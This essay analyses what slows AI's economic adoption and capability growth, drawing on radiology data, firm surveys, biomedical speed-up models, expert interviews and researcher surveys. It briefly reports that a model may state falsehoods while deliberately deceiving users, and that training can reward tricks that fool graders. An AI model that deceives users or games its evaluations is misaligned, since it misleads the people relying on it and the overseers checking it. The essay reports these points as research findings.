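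One famous hospital may not be typical, but broader figures show the same pattern. The Gradient essay notes that job postings for radiologists reached a record in 2021. In September 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American radiology residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, 48% higher than in 2015, so demand for radiologists had evidently not collapsed.

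According to City Journal, the US Food and Drug Administration has approved more than 1,200 AI applications, up from about 40 a decade earlier, and most of them help doctors read scans. But a typical tool looks for one kind of finding, such as bleeding in the brain, whereas a radiologist is responsible for everything visible in the scan.

Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and much of the rest talking to patients and colleagues, supervising scans and teaching. If AI made reading instantaneous, a radiologist could handle about 1.6 times as many scans. If cheaper, faster reading led doctors to order twice as many, hospitals would need more radiologists than before.

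Narayanan says the projected growth in radiology jobs does not seem to be due to anything radiologists are known to do better than AI. Radiologists may be no better than AI at identifying many individual findings, but this is doubtful for the job as a whole. As with the driverless Underground, the obstacle looks purely institutional only if one task is treated as all of a worker's duties. A system that could read any scan, question the patient and advise the surgeon would remove much of the barrier to automation. The remaining barriers would be malpractice law, medical device rules and payment systems.

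### What firms have gained so far

The share of American firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. Both figures come from answers to the same Census Bureau question, reported in August in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of all firms will use AI by early 2031. If adoption instead follows the S-shaped curve common for new technologies, the share will reach half in late 2029. These figures understate AI's reach among workers, because large employers adopt it faster. Still, adoption has been slow compared with the leading models' improvement on tests such as ARC-AGI-3.

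Using AI also doesn't guarantee a profit. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, but the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Projects that began this year may pay off later, and managers can only estimate how much profit is due to AI.

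Software is a good place to look for obstacles other than capability because AI is so capable there. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

Amdahl's law can account for a gap of this size. A 180% increase means 2.8 times as much coding. If writing code is 36% of the work of releasing software, and design, testing, review and approval are the rest, then coding 2.8 times as fast speeds up the whole job by 30%, which is roughly the observed result. Some of the extra coding may also have produced code that nobody needed. Part of the remaining work has a technical cause, since AI's code contains mistakes and people spend time checking for them. The weak downloads are harder to blame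 on the technology, because people have only so much time for new apps.

Employment has not closely followed AI's abilities either. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, split the tasks of almost 900 American occupations into 99,157 smaller tasks and had models from three AI companies rate how much of each task AI could do at different stages of its development. Between early 2023 and mid-2026, the occupations in which AI's abilities grew most did not lose jobs overall, but the number of workers under 30 in them fell by about 8% for each additional standard deviation of growth in AI's abilities. Unemployment among young workers from these occupations did not rise, so employers probably hired fewer young people rather than laying them off.

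That decline came mostly from office and customer service work. Technical occupations, where AI advanced the most, contributed little. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the decline, and others attribute it to remote work or to a slowdown that began before ChatGPT. But if AI's ability alone determined how quickly jobs change, one would expect technical jobs to have changed the most.

### A three-year project in 3.6 months

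Biomedical research is slowed both by institutional delays and by steps that nobody can shorten. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) divides a research project into nine tasks, from literature review to publication. It classes running the experiment as physical and the other eight as cognitive.

To estimate how much AI could speed up these tasks, they collected 20 measured or claimed speed-ups from 16 publications. Most were either below 3 or much higher, with few in between. One system wrote an encyclopedia-style article in eight minutes, a task that takes human editors 10 to 40 hours. From these figures, the researchers chose a factor of 2 for current AI. For a highly autonomous future system, they chose 100 for cognitive work and 25 for physical work. The higher factors come from narrow tasks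 under favourable conditions, so they are a scenario and not a forecast. The formula is

Total time = compressible time ÷ speed-up + fixed time

Their example is a 36-month project, about as long as a PhD, with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are spent on biological processes that cannot go faster, such as cells growing or a tumour developing. With the future system, the cognitive work goes 100 times faster and the other nine months of laboratory work go 25 times faster, so the project takes 24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months.

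| Cognitive work | Laboratory work at today's speed | Laboratory work 2 times faster | Laboratory work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's speed | 36.0 months | 31.5 months | 27.4 months |
| 2 times faster | 24.0 months | 19.5 months | 15.4 months |
| 100 times faster | 12.2 months | 7.7 months | 3.6 months |

The fixed three months' share of the project rises from 8% to 83%. Speeding up everything else another tenfold would save only about 16 days. But the three months are a physical limit, not an institutional one, and the study does not cover replacing experiments with simulations.

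The 24 months treated as compressible in the example include institutional delays. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite average ethics approval times of 50 to 138 days and an average of 199 days from preprint (the version posted before peer review) to publication. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spends only about six hours on a paper per round. If 50 days of ethics approval and 199 days of publishing could not be shortened, the project would take almost 12 months, and the tenfold speed-up would shrink to threefold. Most of that delay would matter little to other scientists, who can read the preprint before the paper is published.

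Hebenstreit and colleagues then surveyed eight researchers who had led biomedical projects published in high-impact journals. The projects had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the example, and 73% of that time was cognitive work. The researchers rated 12 possible limits on the acceleration. Uptake by the scientific community was the only one that all eight rated as at least moderate, with four calling it major and two crucial. Most rated the need for people to set the strategic direction as minor or insignificant.

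The experts also doubted the speed-ups themselves. All seven who answered thought a factor of 100 was too high for designing experiments, and seven of eight thought it was too high for generating hypotheses. Seven of eight thought a factor of 25 was too high for running experiments. They found high factors more plausible for ethics approval and for writing and publishing papers, much of which is institutional. Their answers therefore give some support to both sides.

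With only eight experts, a unanimous answer would be compatible with up to 31% of such scientists disagreeing, even if the researchers had chosen them at random. The experts also had to choose from the researchers' list of limits. The scenario had already told them to imagine that everyone used the new system, so it isn't entirely clear what the experts meant by uptake.

### Whether slow adoption is just good sense

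One expert said that the high initial cost of AI would require "phenomenal trust in results". Trust depends partly on how often the results are right, so one objection to the whole case is that institutions may be slow to adopt AI because it is unreliable. The barrier would then be technical, even though it looks institutional.

Hospital administrators might think staff are resisting AI when the staff are responding to a tool that is usually wrong. *Barriers and How to Address Them*, a text on clinical AI, reports that clinicians have overridden more than 90% of alerts in some traditional decision-support systems, and calls this a rational adaptation to alerts that mostly carry no useful information. It also mentions a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When Wong and colleagues tested the program at a Michigan hospital system in 2021, it raised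 alerts for 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

This program was much simpler than a language model, but the objection also applies to current agents. OpenAI's agents completed fewer than a fifth of its longer research tasks without help, so a firm has good reason to leave such work to people. Narayanan's own list of speed limits includes safety and the gap between capability and reliability, both at least partly technical under the counterfactual test.

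However, unreliability can't explain why people leave better tools unused. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. These models were generally more accurate than the alternatives people used. Cost and slower answers may have put some users off, but many probably did not know which model to choose. When GPT-5 introduced automatic selection in August 2025, use of reasoning models rose dramatically. This supports the idea that habits matter, but also shows that a product change can sometimes get around them quickly.

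Institutions can ignore reliable technology for a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. A hospital that loses money by preventing admissions would have more reason to refuse a prediction tool if the tool's predictions improved.

### A system that replaces a whole worker

The other objection is that previous technologies needed so much reorganisation because they did only part of a job. A firm that buys a tool for summarising documents has to decide who will use it, who will check its output and what those people will do with the time they save. A system that could do everything a remote employee does could use the same email account and software and report to the same manager, so the organisation chart would stay the same.

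The comparison with factories is weak. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little because the rest of the factory stayed the same. But replacing an $80,000 salary with $8,000 of computing saves $72,000 a year, even if the firm changes nothing else. New firms could also start with AI workers and undercut those that hesitated. oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but this doesn't mean it will continue to resemble past technologies.

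Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that no such system exists. It would need the reliability, judgement and ability to learn on the job that current agents lack, so the objection applies only once researchers have solved the hardest technical problems. They would be right, but if solving those problems would also remove most of the need to reorganise, then part of the difficulty of reorganising is technical.

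A better reply is that the objection applies only to barriers inside the firm. A perfect AI radiologist would still need the legal right to sign its reports, and someone would have to pay for its mistakes. A thousand AI biologists would have to share the same laboratories and wait for approval from the same ethics boards. Some customers would still want to deal with a person.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) considers the theory correct unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones, though he also argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The 2025 guide had already acknowledged that the theory is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself.

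### Data that could separate the explanations

Adoption figures alone cannot show why adoption is slow, because caution about errors, legal barriers and the cost of reorganising would all produce the same pattern. To separate these causes, researchers would have to find cases where one changes and the others stay the same.

One such comparison is between American hospitals that earn more when they do more procedures and those that are paid in a way that rewards keeping patients healthy. If the second group adopts the same preventive tool much faster, the cause is the payment system, since the tool makes the same mistakes in both groups. Researchers could also compare states with different licensing rules but similar hospitals.

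Software updates allow the opposite comparison, in which the rules stay the same and reliability changes. Vendors often upgrade all their customers at once. If the new version makes half as many mistakes and customers soon give it much more work, concern about errors was probably limiting their use. If their use doesn't change for a year or two, something else is limiting it. Vendors have records of both errors and use, but seldom publish them together.

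Comparing new firms with old ones could show how much the need to reorganise holds firms back, because a new firm has nothing to reorganise. If start-ups turn extra code into far more releases and revenue than established companies do, old structures are a large part of the problem. If both get about 30% more releases and hardly any more downloads, the limit is more likely to be the remaining work or the number of interested customers. To test the second objection, firms could record how many procedures they have to change before an agent can take over a job, and how many weeks that takes. Both numbers should fall as agents become more like complete workers.

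Dominski and colleagues have already run a rough version of the counterfactual test. For each small task, they asked language models what the technology could do by itself, then what it could do given economic, regulatory and organisational constraints. The difference between the two answers is an estimate of how much those constraints matter. Because the answers are the models' opinions, someone would need to check a sample of tasks against what happens in workplaces, preferably with the people who do the work.

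## What experts say when asked to name the barriers

Dominski and colleagues asked language models what holds AI back. Other researchers have asked the people who build and study AI systems similar questions.

A survey that asks when AI will reach some level of ability can show how much experts disagree, but not why they disagree or what would change their minds. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) recommends starting with interviews, because the interviewer can fit the questions to what each person knows. A machine-learning researcher knows where the methods she uses fail, and a psychologist knows what people can do that machines can't, but neither is trained to predict when AGI will arrive. Interviews can also turn up barriers the interviewer had not thought of, while a questionnaire with a fixed list of options mostly collects opinions about those options.

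Interviews take time, so samples are small. The number of people who mention a barrier also doesn't measure its importance. Suppose 20 of 25 experts think scarce data is a serious problem, but each has a one-in-four chance of bringing it up in an hour's conversation. On average, five will mention it. If 12 experts worry about computing power and the interviewer happens to ask about chips, 11 may mention computing power. Counting mentions would then rank it above data, though more experts worry about data. A barrier that only one person mentions may also turn out to be decisive. Cremer and Whittlestone therefore suggest following the interviews with a much larger survey to find out which barriers most experts accept.

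### Forty limits of deep learning

Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020 and published the results in 2021. She asked what limits deep learning's progress toward "high-level machine intelligence", which she defined as matching average adults on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically useful work. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is the method behind almost all of today's leading AI systems. Fifteen of the experts worked in machine learning or computer science, and the others were psychologists, philosophers, mathematicians, neuroscientists and an engineer. Cremer chose them for the variety of their arguments and did not try to represent the whole field.

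Cremer asked experts, for example, what deep learning would never be able to do and why nobody could yet automate the discussion section of a scientific paper. The questions varied with each person's expertise, so counting mentions would have meant even less than usual. She listed all 40 limitations they named, without ranking them. She kept each expert's own terms, so some items probably describe the same problem under different names.

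All 25 experts considered deep learning useful. The optimists thought that the basic discoveries might already have been made and that more data and computing power could produce new skills, such as planning. The pessimists thought that important ideas were missing and that scaling up was too inefficient to make up for them. One pessimist said that deep learning works when there is plenty of labelled data and the task is well defined, which excludes many of the tasks people care about. People now make much the same argument about verifiable tasks, though deep learning can do far more than it could then. One optimist expected incremental work, such as training networks on code from GitHub, to lead to superintelligence. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, but superintelligence has not yet been achieved.

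Cremer traced the disagreement to five open questions by looking for issues that both sides used to support opposite conclusions:

- Do neural networks form abstract concepts?
- Is their success on new examples a reason for optimism?
- Do they need models of cause and effect, and can they learn them?
- Will they learn to plan far ahead if their training environments are complex enough?
- Do they have to learn by acting in the real world?

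Some of the disagreement may have been about what words like "generalise" mean. One researcher might say a network generalises if it recognises a cat in a new photograph, while another might want it to recognise a cat in a cave painting after seeing only photographs.

### How the list has aged

*Canaries in Technology Mines*, by Cremer and Whittlestone, used the same interviews to define 34 abilities that deep learning still lacked in 2020. Here is how a dozen of them look in late 2026.

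| Missing ability | Evidence since then | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Chatbots rarely make grammatical mistakes | Gone |
| Answering open questions about images | Leading chatbots do this routinely | Gone |
| Finding mathematical proofs | AI has produced computer-checked proofs of open problems | Gone |
| Learning everything relevant in simulation | Robots learn to walk this way, but not to fold cloth | Reduced |
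| Estimating uncertainty | Stated confidence has become more accurate, but models still guess when they don't know | Reduced |
| Proposing theories and hypotheses | AI sometimes predicts better than experts which ideas will work, but agents drop their own ideas after poor tests | Reduced |
| Coping without clear rewards or quick feedback | GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI's agents complete few long research tasks unaided | Reduced |
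| Flexible memory | Written notes help models with facts, but less with skills | Reduced |
| Learning from little data | Models still train on thousands of times more text than a person reads | Standing |
| Continual learning | Most deployed models have fixed weights | Standing |
| Choosing a measure of success that matches the real goal | Experts still write the rubrics, and training can reward tricks that fool the grader | Standing |
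| Conscious perception | There is no accepted test | Unknown |

The proportions in the table mean little, because it covers abilities for which there is clear evidence, not a random sample of the 34. But developers had either a huge supply of examples or an automatic check for each ability that AI has gained. The remaining problems mostly concern how a system learns and what it should aim for.

Readers began arguing about the list almost as soon as it appeared. One pointed out on an online forum that the interviews predated GPT-3, the 2020 model that showed how much language models could improve with scale, and called some of the quotes obsolete. Cremer replied that no expert's position rested on a few papers, so a year's progress would not settle the disagreement, and that both sides relied partly on worldviews nobody could yet disprove. In 2023, another reader wrote on the forum that AI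 had already "smashed through" most of the barriers, and gave grammar as an example.

The 2023 comment was right about grammar, but it went too far if it meant that little of the list remained. Continual learning and learning from little data are still unsolved three years later, and they matter more than grammar for automating jobs. Cremer's reply fairly describes what the experts believed, but it is a weaker defence of the list, since many of the items were specific enough to test and several have failed.

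Cremer and Whittlestone also made a testable prediction that progress on certain abilities would be an early warning of rapid progress elsewhere. They mapped which abilities would help unlock others and looked for those that would help unlock the most. In the 2020 version, these were flexible memory and symbol-like representations, meaning abstract, separate concepts that a system can recombine. They called such abilities canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air.

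One arrow ran from flexible memory to coping with delayed rewards, on the grounds that an agent has to remember what it did and what happened afterwards. The jump in GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 scores once it could keep its earlier reasoning fits this well. The other canary, symbol-like representations, is harder to judge. The map shows grammar and mathematics depending on them, and language models have learned both although nobody designed such representations into them. The networks may have formed something similar during training. The map could then still be right, but outsiders would have seen no warning from the canary. The two researchers drew the map by themselves and called the result preliminary.

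### What stands between AI and most cognitive work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked a similar question after language models became widespread. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* summarises an AISI report on what AI still lacks before it could automate most cognitive labour. The evidence came from interviews with experts inside and outside the institute, a literature review, and a workshop with AISI researchers. The report's target excludes robotics and the delay between building a capable system and deploying it widely, which AISI thinks could be considerable.

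The report identifies eight limitations, and AISI's October 2025 summary has sections on six of them. For each one, AISI suggests evidence that would indicate progress.

| Limitation | Suggested sign of progress | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to verify | Winning an officially judged competition that no computer can grade, such as an essay prize | METR finds that models still lag on such tasks |
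| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer time horizons, including outside software | GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish tasks of about a working week |
| Complex environments | Better results in field tests | OpenAI's agents succeed at 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks, often with help |
| Reliability | Better scores on tests of hallucination and long chains of reasoning | Agents break rules less often, but may fail a task they solved on an earlier run |
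| Adaptability | Methods of updating a model's weights that work outside the laboratory | Most deployed models still have fixed weights |
| Original insight | AI hypotheses that hold up more often, and AI-written papers in leading journals | AI has proved open conjectures, but experts rejected both AI papers in the NeurIPS experiments |

AISI gives two examples of field tests. In Anthropic's Project Vend, Claude ran a vending machine and failed to make a profit. In AI Village, teams of agents take on projects such as raising money for charity. These tests are harder to interpret than benchmarks because a vending machine can lose money for many reasons, but they include the interruptions and difficult customers that benchmarks leave out.

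The section on reliability distinguishes three reasons a model may state something false. It may not know better, its training may have rewarded confident answers, or it may be deliberately deceiving the user. More knowledge would help only with the first. A falling hallucination rate could also mean only that the developer has changed how it rewards uncertainty.

The forecast for long tasks already looks too cautious. AISI extended a trend in which METR's time horizon doubled every seven months, and projected that models would complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate by 2030. A working month is about four working weeks, so going from a week to a month takes two doublings. If GPT-6 Astra can handle a week's work and horizons now double every 3.6 months, models would reach a month in 2027. Models have also improved quickly at original insight. Most of AISI's interviewees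 considered its absence a major shortcoming in 2025, but few people would now say this about mathematics without some qualification.

AISI mainly interviewed experts who think that scaling up language models could be enough to reach AGI, because it wanted to study barriers in the relatively near future. It acknowledges that the report does not cover the full range of expert opinion. This choice probably affected the list of barriers considerably. Experts who expect current methods to succeed will tend to name things that those methods do badly but are getting better at, while those who expect them to fail are more likely to name a missing mechanism, as Cremer's pessimists did. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, the full report, attributes much of the progress on these limitations to greater computing power, which one would expect its interviewees to emphasise.

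Some of the experts thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning, even though AISI had mostly selected people who were optimistic about current methods.

### Interviews about automating AI research

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked about AI that contributes meaningfully to the development of the most advanced models, a narrower target than AISI's. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from other technology firms and non-profits.

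Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of research, and eventually runs whole projects. Possible limits on this progress came up in 16 interviews, with computing power mentioned in 11 and data in five. Some of those who mentioned computing power saw it as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, while others thought physical limits might rule out explosive growth.

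Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. But two of them argued that AI can already generate any number of ideas, and that the difficulty is telling the good ones from the bad. A PhD student said this might be hard to learn because models tend to learn what is typical, while most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable. Experts with decades of experience also struggle to spot the valuable ones.

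A company researcher proposed that the threshold for self-improvement is a model's ability to evaluate and rank its own answers. The researcher said that models could not do this at all until recently, and that once they can do it well, progress will no longer have to wait for people. A year later, the AI reviewer in the NeurIPS experiments gave mixed advice, which suggests that models were not yet good at evaluation.

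### Who agreed to talk, and who coded the answers

Field and colleagues recruited seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", eight from conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. They looked for people who would disagree, but most of those they found had already worked on or thought about the subject, and only one in seven of those invited took part.

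This kind of selection can change a result a lot. Suppose 60 of the 182 people invited thought automating AI research was an urgent risk, and 15 of those 60 agreed to an interview, along with 10 of the other 122. Then 60% of the participants would hold this view, but only 33% of those invited. In the study, 20 of the 25 participants identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. One of them said that most AI researchers probably don't think about the problem at all.

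The small sample also adds uncertainty. If five people in a random sample of 25 mention data, the true share in the whole field could be from about 7% to 41%. For computing power, which 11 people mentioned, the range is 24% to 65%. The two ranges overlap, and both assume a random sample, which this wasn't.

The counts also depend on coding, which means sorting what people said in the interviews into categories. The study's first author conducted the interviews and identified the themes alone. Usually, a second person codes the same transcripts without seeing the first person's results. Suppose two coders each find the distinction between ideas and execution in 15 of 25 interviews, and they agree about 19 interviews overall. They would agree on about 13 by chance alone. With a single coder, nobody can tell whether another person would have counted 10 or 20 instead of 15. Cremer also did all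 the interviewing and coding herself, but she used counts less.

Another figure from the study shows how easily such numbers shift, and how a reader's impression can depend on which one they see. In their abstract, Field and colleagues write that 17 of 25 participants expected companies and governments to reserve advanced research systems increasingly for internal use. In the results, half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep such models internal. The slight difference in wording may account for some of the gap.

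### The divide between companies and universities

Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through incremental improvements. Academics were more divided. Several expected major obstacles that would require new concepts, but one professor described much of AI research as an enormous search through possible settings and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

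The groups are so small that chance could produce a divide like this. Suppose six of the seven company researchers and four of the nine academics saw a clear path. If their employer made no difference to their views, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still arise about one time in eight.

The coding is a further problem. Claude, not a person, classified each participant's view of the path ahead. In their published example prompt, Field and colleagues told Claude what type of organisation the participant worked for, and they used similar prompts for the other questions. A coder who knows this may read a vague answer as optimistic if it came from an AI company and as sceptical if it came from a professor. Rerunning the transcripts without the employer in the prompt would be an easy way to check this.

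The divide is probably real all the same, because the participants described it. People at the companies said their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improving AI, and that they had seen one objection after another turn out to be wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism. One said a researcher who raised the subject at a university risked being treated as "a bit of a crackpot".

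These accounts do not show which group is better placed to judge. Company researchers see new models months before anyone else, which is a good reason to take them seriously. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have to impress investors. Comparing them with former employees can roughly separate these explanations, because former employees have worked inside the companies but have less reason to promote them. The four former employees had mixed views, which is some evidence that inside knowledge does not make everyone an optimist, though the sample is small and sceptics may be more likely to leave.

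Later developments partly support each side. One company researcher named a 40-hour time horizon as an important milestone and guessed that it was five doublings away, at about four months each, which would have put it in spring 2027. If the report about GPT-6 Astra is right, AI reached it at least six months early. But the PhD student who doubted that models could produce ideas that change a field has not clearly been proved wrong, at least outside mathematics. Perhaps the two groups disagreed more about how much of research is well defined than about how fast AI would improve at well-defined work.

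### Why the lists differ

The dates explain some of the differences. Cremer's experts named grammar because language models were still poor writers in 2019. Long tasks have their own section in AISI's summary but are not among the 34 abilities from Cremer's interviews, presumably because hardly any system could attempt a day's work then. People notice some barriers only after AI has overcome earlier ones, so even a complete list from 2026 would probably miss some of the obstacles of 2030.

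The barriers people name also depend on what they are asked about. Field and colleagues' interviewees raised computing power more often than any other limit, but AISI's summary does not include it among the limitations. AISI asked which abilities AI systems lack, whereas Field and colleagues asked what could slow down a process, and a process can run short of chips even if every system in it is capable. By the counterfactual test, the missing abilities on AISI's list are technical barriers, but a shortage of chips is a supply limit.

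The choice of experts affects how fundamental the barriers sound. Cremer's psychologists and philosophers compared machines with minds and named missing faculties, such as common sense and causal reasoning. AISI's experts mostly compared current models with the next generation and named weaknesses that a developer could measure. The two groups may sometimes be describing the same problem. An agent that loses money running a vending machine might lack common sense or do badly in complex environments, and an interview can't show which description is more accurate.

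A lack of original ideas, or of the judgement to recognise them, appears as a barrier in all three studies. This makes it a stronger candidate for a lasting barrier than anything that appears in only one, though the studies aren't fully independent, since researchers read the same papers and follow the same benchmarks. Continual learning appears in both Cremer's and AISI's work, but Field and colleagues do not list it among the main constraints, even though they recruited some participants through a workshop on the subject. AI research may need it less than most jobs do, because much of what a new researcher needs to know is already in published papers and code.

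None of the three studies can show whether robotics is a harder problem than these. Cremer defined her target by cognitive tests, AISI by cognitive labour, and Field and colleagues by AI research, so an expert who considered dexterous hands the greatest unsolved problem in AI had little reason to mention them. Legal and institutional barriers to using AI were also unlikely to come up, although Hebenstreit and colleagues' biomedical experts took slow uptake seriously when asked about it.

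## What surveys and forecasts show, and how well earlier ones held up

Interviews with 25 people cannot show how common an opinion is. A survey with fixed answers gives a better estimate, because hundreds or thousands of researchers answer the same questions and a later survey can repeat them. But it can miss barriers that are not among the listed answers.

Some surveys ask directly about barriers to AI progress, while others ask when AI will be able to do a particular task. Direct answers identify a barrier but don't show how long it will take to overcome, since an expert who says that AI needs new ideas may expect them in two years or in fifty. Forecasts give a date but often leave the barrier unclear. A researcher who expects robots to fold laundry by 2032 may be thinking of scarce data, poor dexterity or unreliability.

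### The 76% who doubted scaling

The best-known direct question comes from a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in companies, and about a fifth were students. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports the headline result that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

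"Current AI approaches" has no fixed meaning, and journalists interpreted it differently. Live Science took it to mean large language models in *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, while TechSpot took it to mean adding more computing power and data to current models. A researcher could easily accept one version and reject the other, for example by expecting little from larger language models but a great deal from reinforcement learning on more kinds of task.

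The timing made this worse, because AAAI's panel worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when the first models trained to reason at length were coming out. Some respondents probably counted that training as a current approach and others as a new one. It is also hard to say whether a 2026 agent, with its tools and memory files, is a scaled-up version of what existed then.

The 76% figure also doesn't distinguish between respondents' reasons. A respondent who thinks AI needs a body would have chosen the same answer as one who thinks it needs continual learning.

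The large share of academics matters too. If all 475 people answered the question, the result could have come from every academic and only 27% of everyone else doubting that scaling would work. The real split was surely less extreme, but in interviews Field and colleagues also found academics more sceptical than company researchers.

### A similar question in October 2026

The news site Cybernews asked a similar question of 103 researchers who had written or contributed to AI papers. According to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence would take a breakthrough.

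The surveys differ in wording and samples, and "current methods" now include almost two more years of inventions, so the fall from 76% to 52% does not necessarily show a change of mind. With 103 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

In the same survey, 22.3% of respondents said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five, for a total of 66%. Since 52.4% said AGI takes a fundamental breakthrough, and the two groups add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of respondents must believe both that a breakthrough is needed and that AGI is here or less than about five years away. A researcher who says that something fundamental is missing is therefore not necessarily predicting a long wait.

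### Bodies, facts and reasoning

AAAI also asked about particular research topics, and respondents chose which to answer. Only 31%, or about 147 people, answered the questions on embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems that act in a physical environment. AAAI warns that this group was self-selected. Three-quarters of them agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. When asked whether embodied AI research needs robots or can use simulated worlds, 20% (about 29 people, or 6% of the whole sample) called robotics essential.

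About 60% of respondents disagreed that researchers would soon solve factuality, the problem of keeping systems from outputting false statements. Research into new neural network architectures had the most support as a remedy, with 73% considering it important, compared with 70% for external fact-checking tools. In the evaluation section, 58% expected organisations to be reluctant to deploy AI without more convincing tests. This is the closest AAAI came to asking whether unreliability keeps AI out of use, although a company may hesitate to deploy even a reliable system if it cannot measure that reliability.

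The answers on reasoning are harder to interpret. About 62% of respondents estimated that symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons at a human level. When a language model writes a proof and a Lean program checks it, the combination uses both neural and symbolic techniques, but nobody could say what percentage of it is symbolic.

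These results can't be combined into a ranking, because different people answered each part and the scales do not match. Someone could agree that embodiment is important, doubt that factuality will be solved soon, and still think the greatest barrier is something else.

### Laundry, house wiring and theorems

AI Impacts, a research project based in Berkeley, took the indirect approach in its October 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports forecasts from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey covered 39 tasks, and about 250 people estimated when each would become feasible. A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to, so the dates are meant to exclude slow adoption.

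Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for a task. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. This can produce a year that no respondent would have chosen. If one expert gives a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives 10%, the average for 2047 is 50%, even though the two strongly disagree and neither thinks the chance is close to even.

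The respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Grace and colleagues plotted most tasks on a chart that runs from 2025 to about 2035 and the most distant ones on a second chart with a much longer scale. Some examples show how physical and digital tasks were distributed:

| Expected date | Digital tasks | Physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| By about 2035 | Building a payment website, fine-tuning a language model, imitating a hit singer | Folding laundry, assembling LEGO from instructions |
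| On the longer scale | Writing a machine-learning paper, proving publishable theorems, solving a Millennium Prize problem | Wiring a house |

The researchers expected a robot to fold laundry and a program to build a payment website within the same ten years, and they placed both wiring a house and research mathematics far in the future. They evidently did not see robotics as a separate and much harder category.

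AI has since proved open conjectures, some with computer-checked proofs, but no robot has been shown wiring a house. The chart labels shorten longer descriptions, so it is arguable whether AI has met the full description of the theorem task. Still, the experts seem to have overestimated how hard mathematics would be for AI compared with electrical work.

Earlier surveys provide slight evidence that opinion had been moving in this direction. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants, but earlier dates for AI researchers. The first three jobs involve handling objects or dealing with people face to face. Four occupations are too few to establish a pattern, and all four dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023.

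### Every task or every occupation

The survey's most quoted result is a 50% chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence", which Grace and colleagues defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other respondents estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

This sequence makes little sense, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and combining them is itself a task. Once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. Both questions also included instructions to consider feasibility, not adoption. If respondents followed them, the 69-year gap can't measure how long law or habit will protect jobs.

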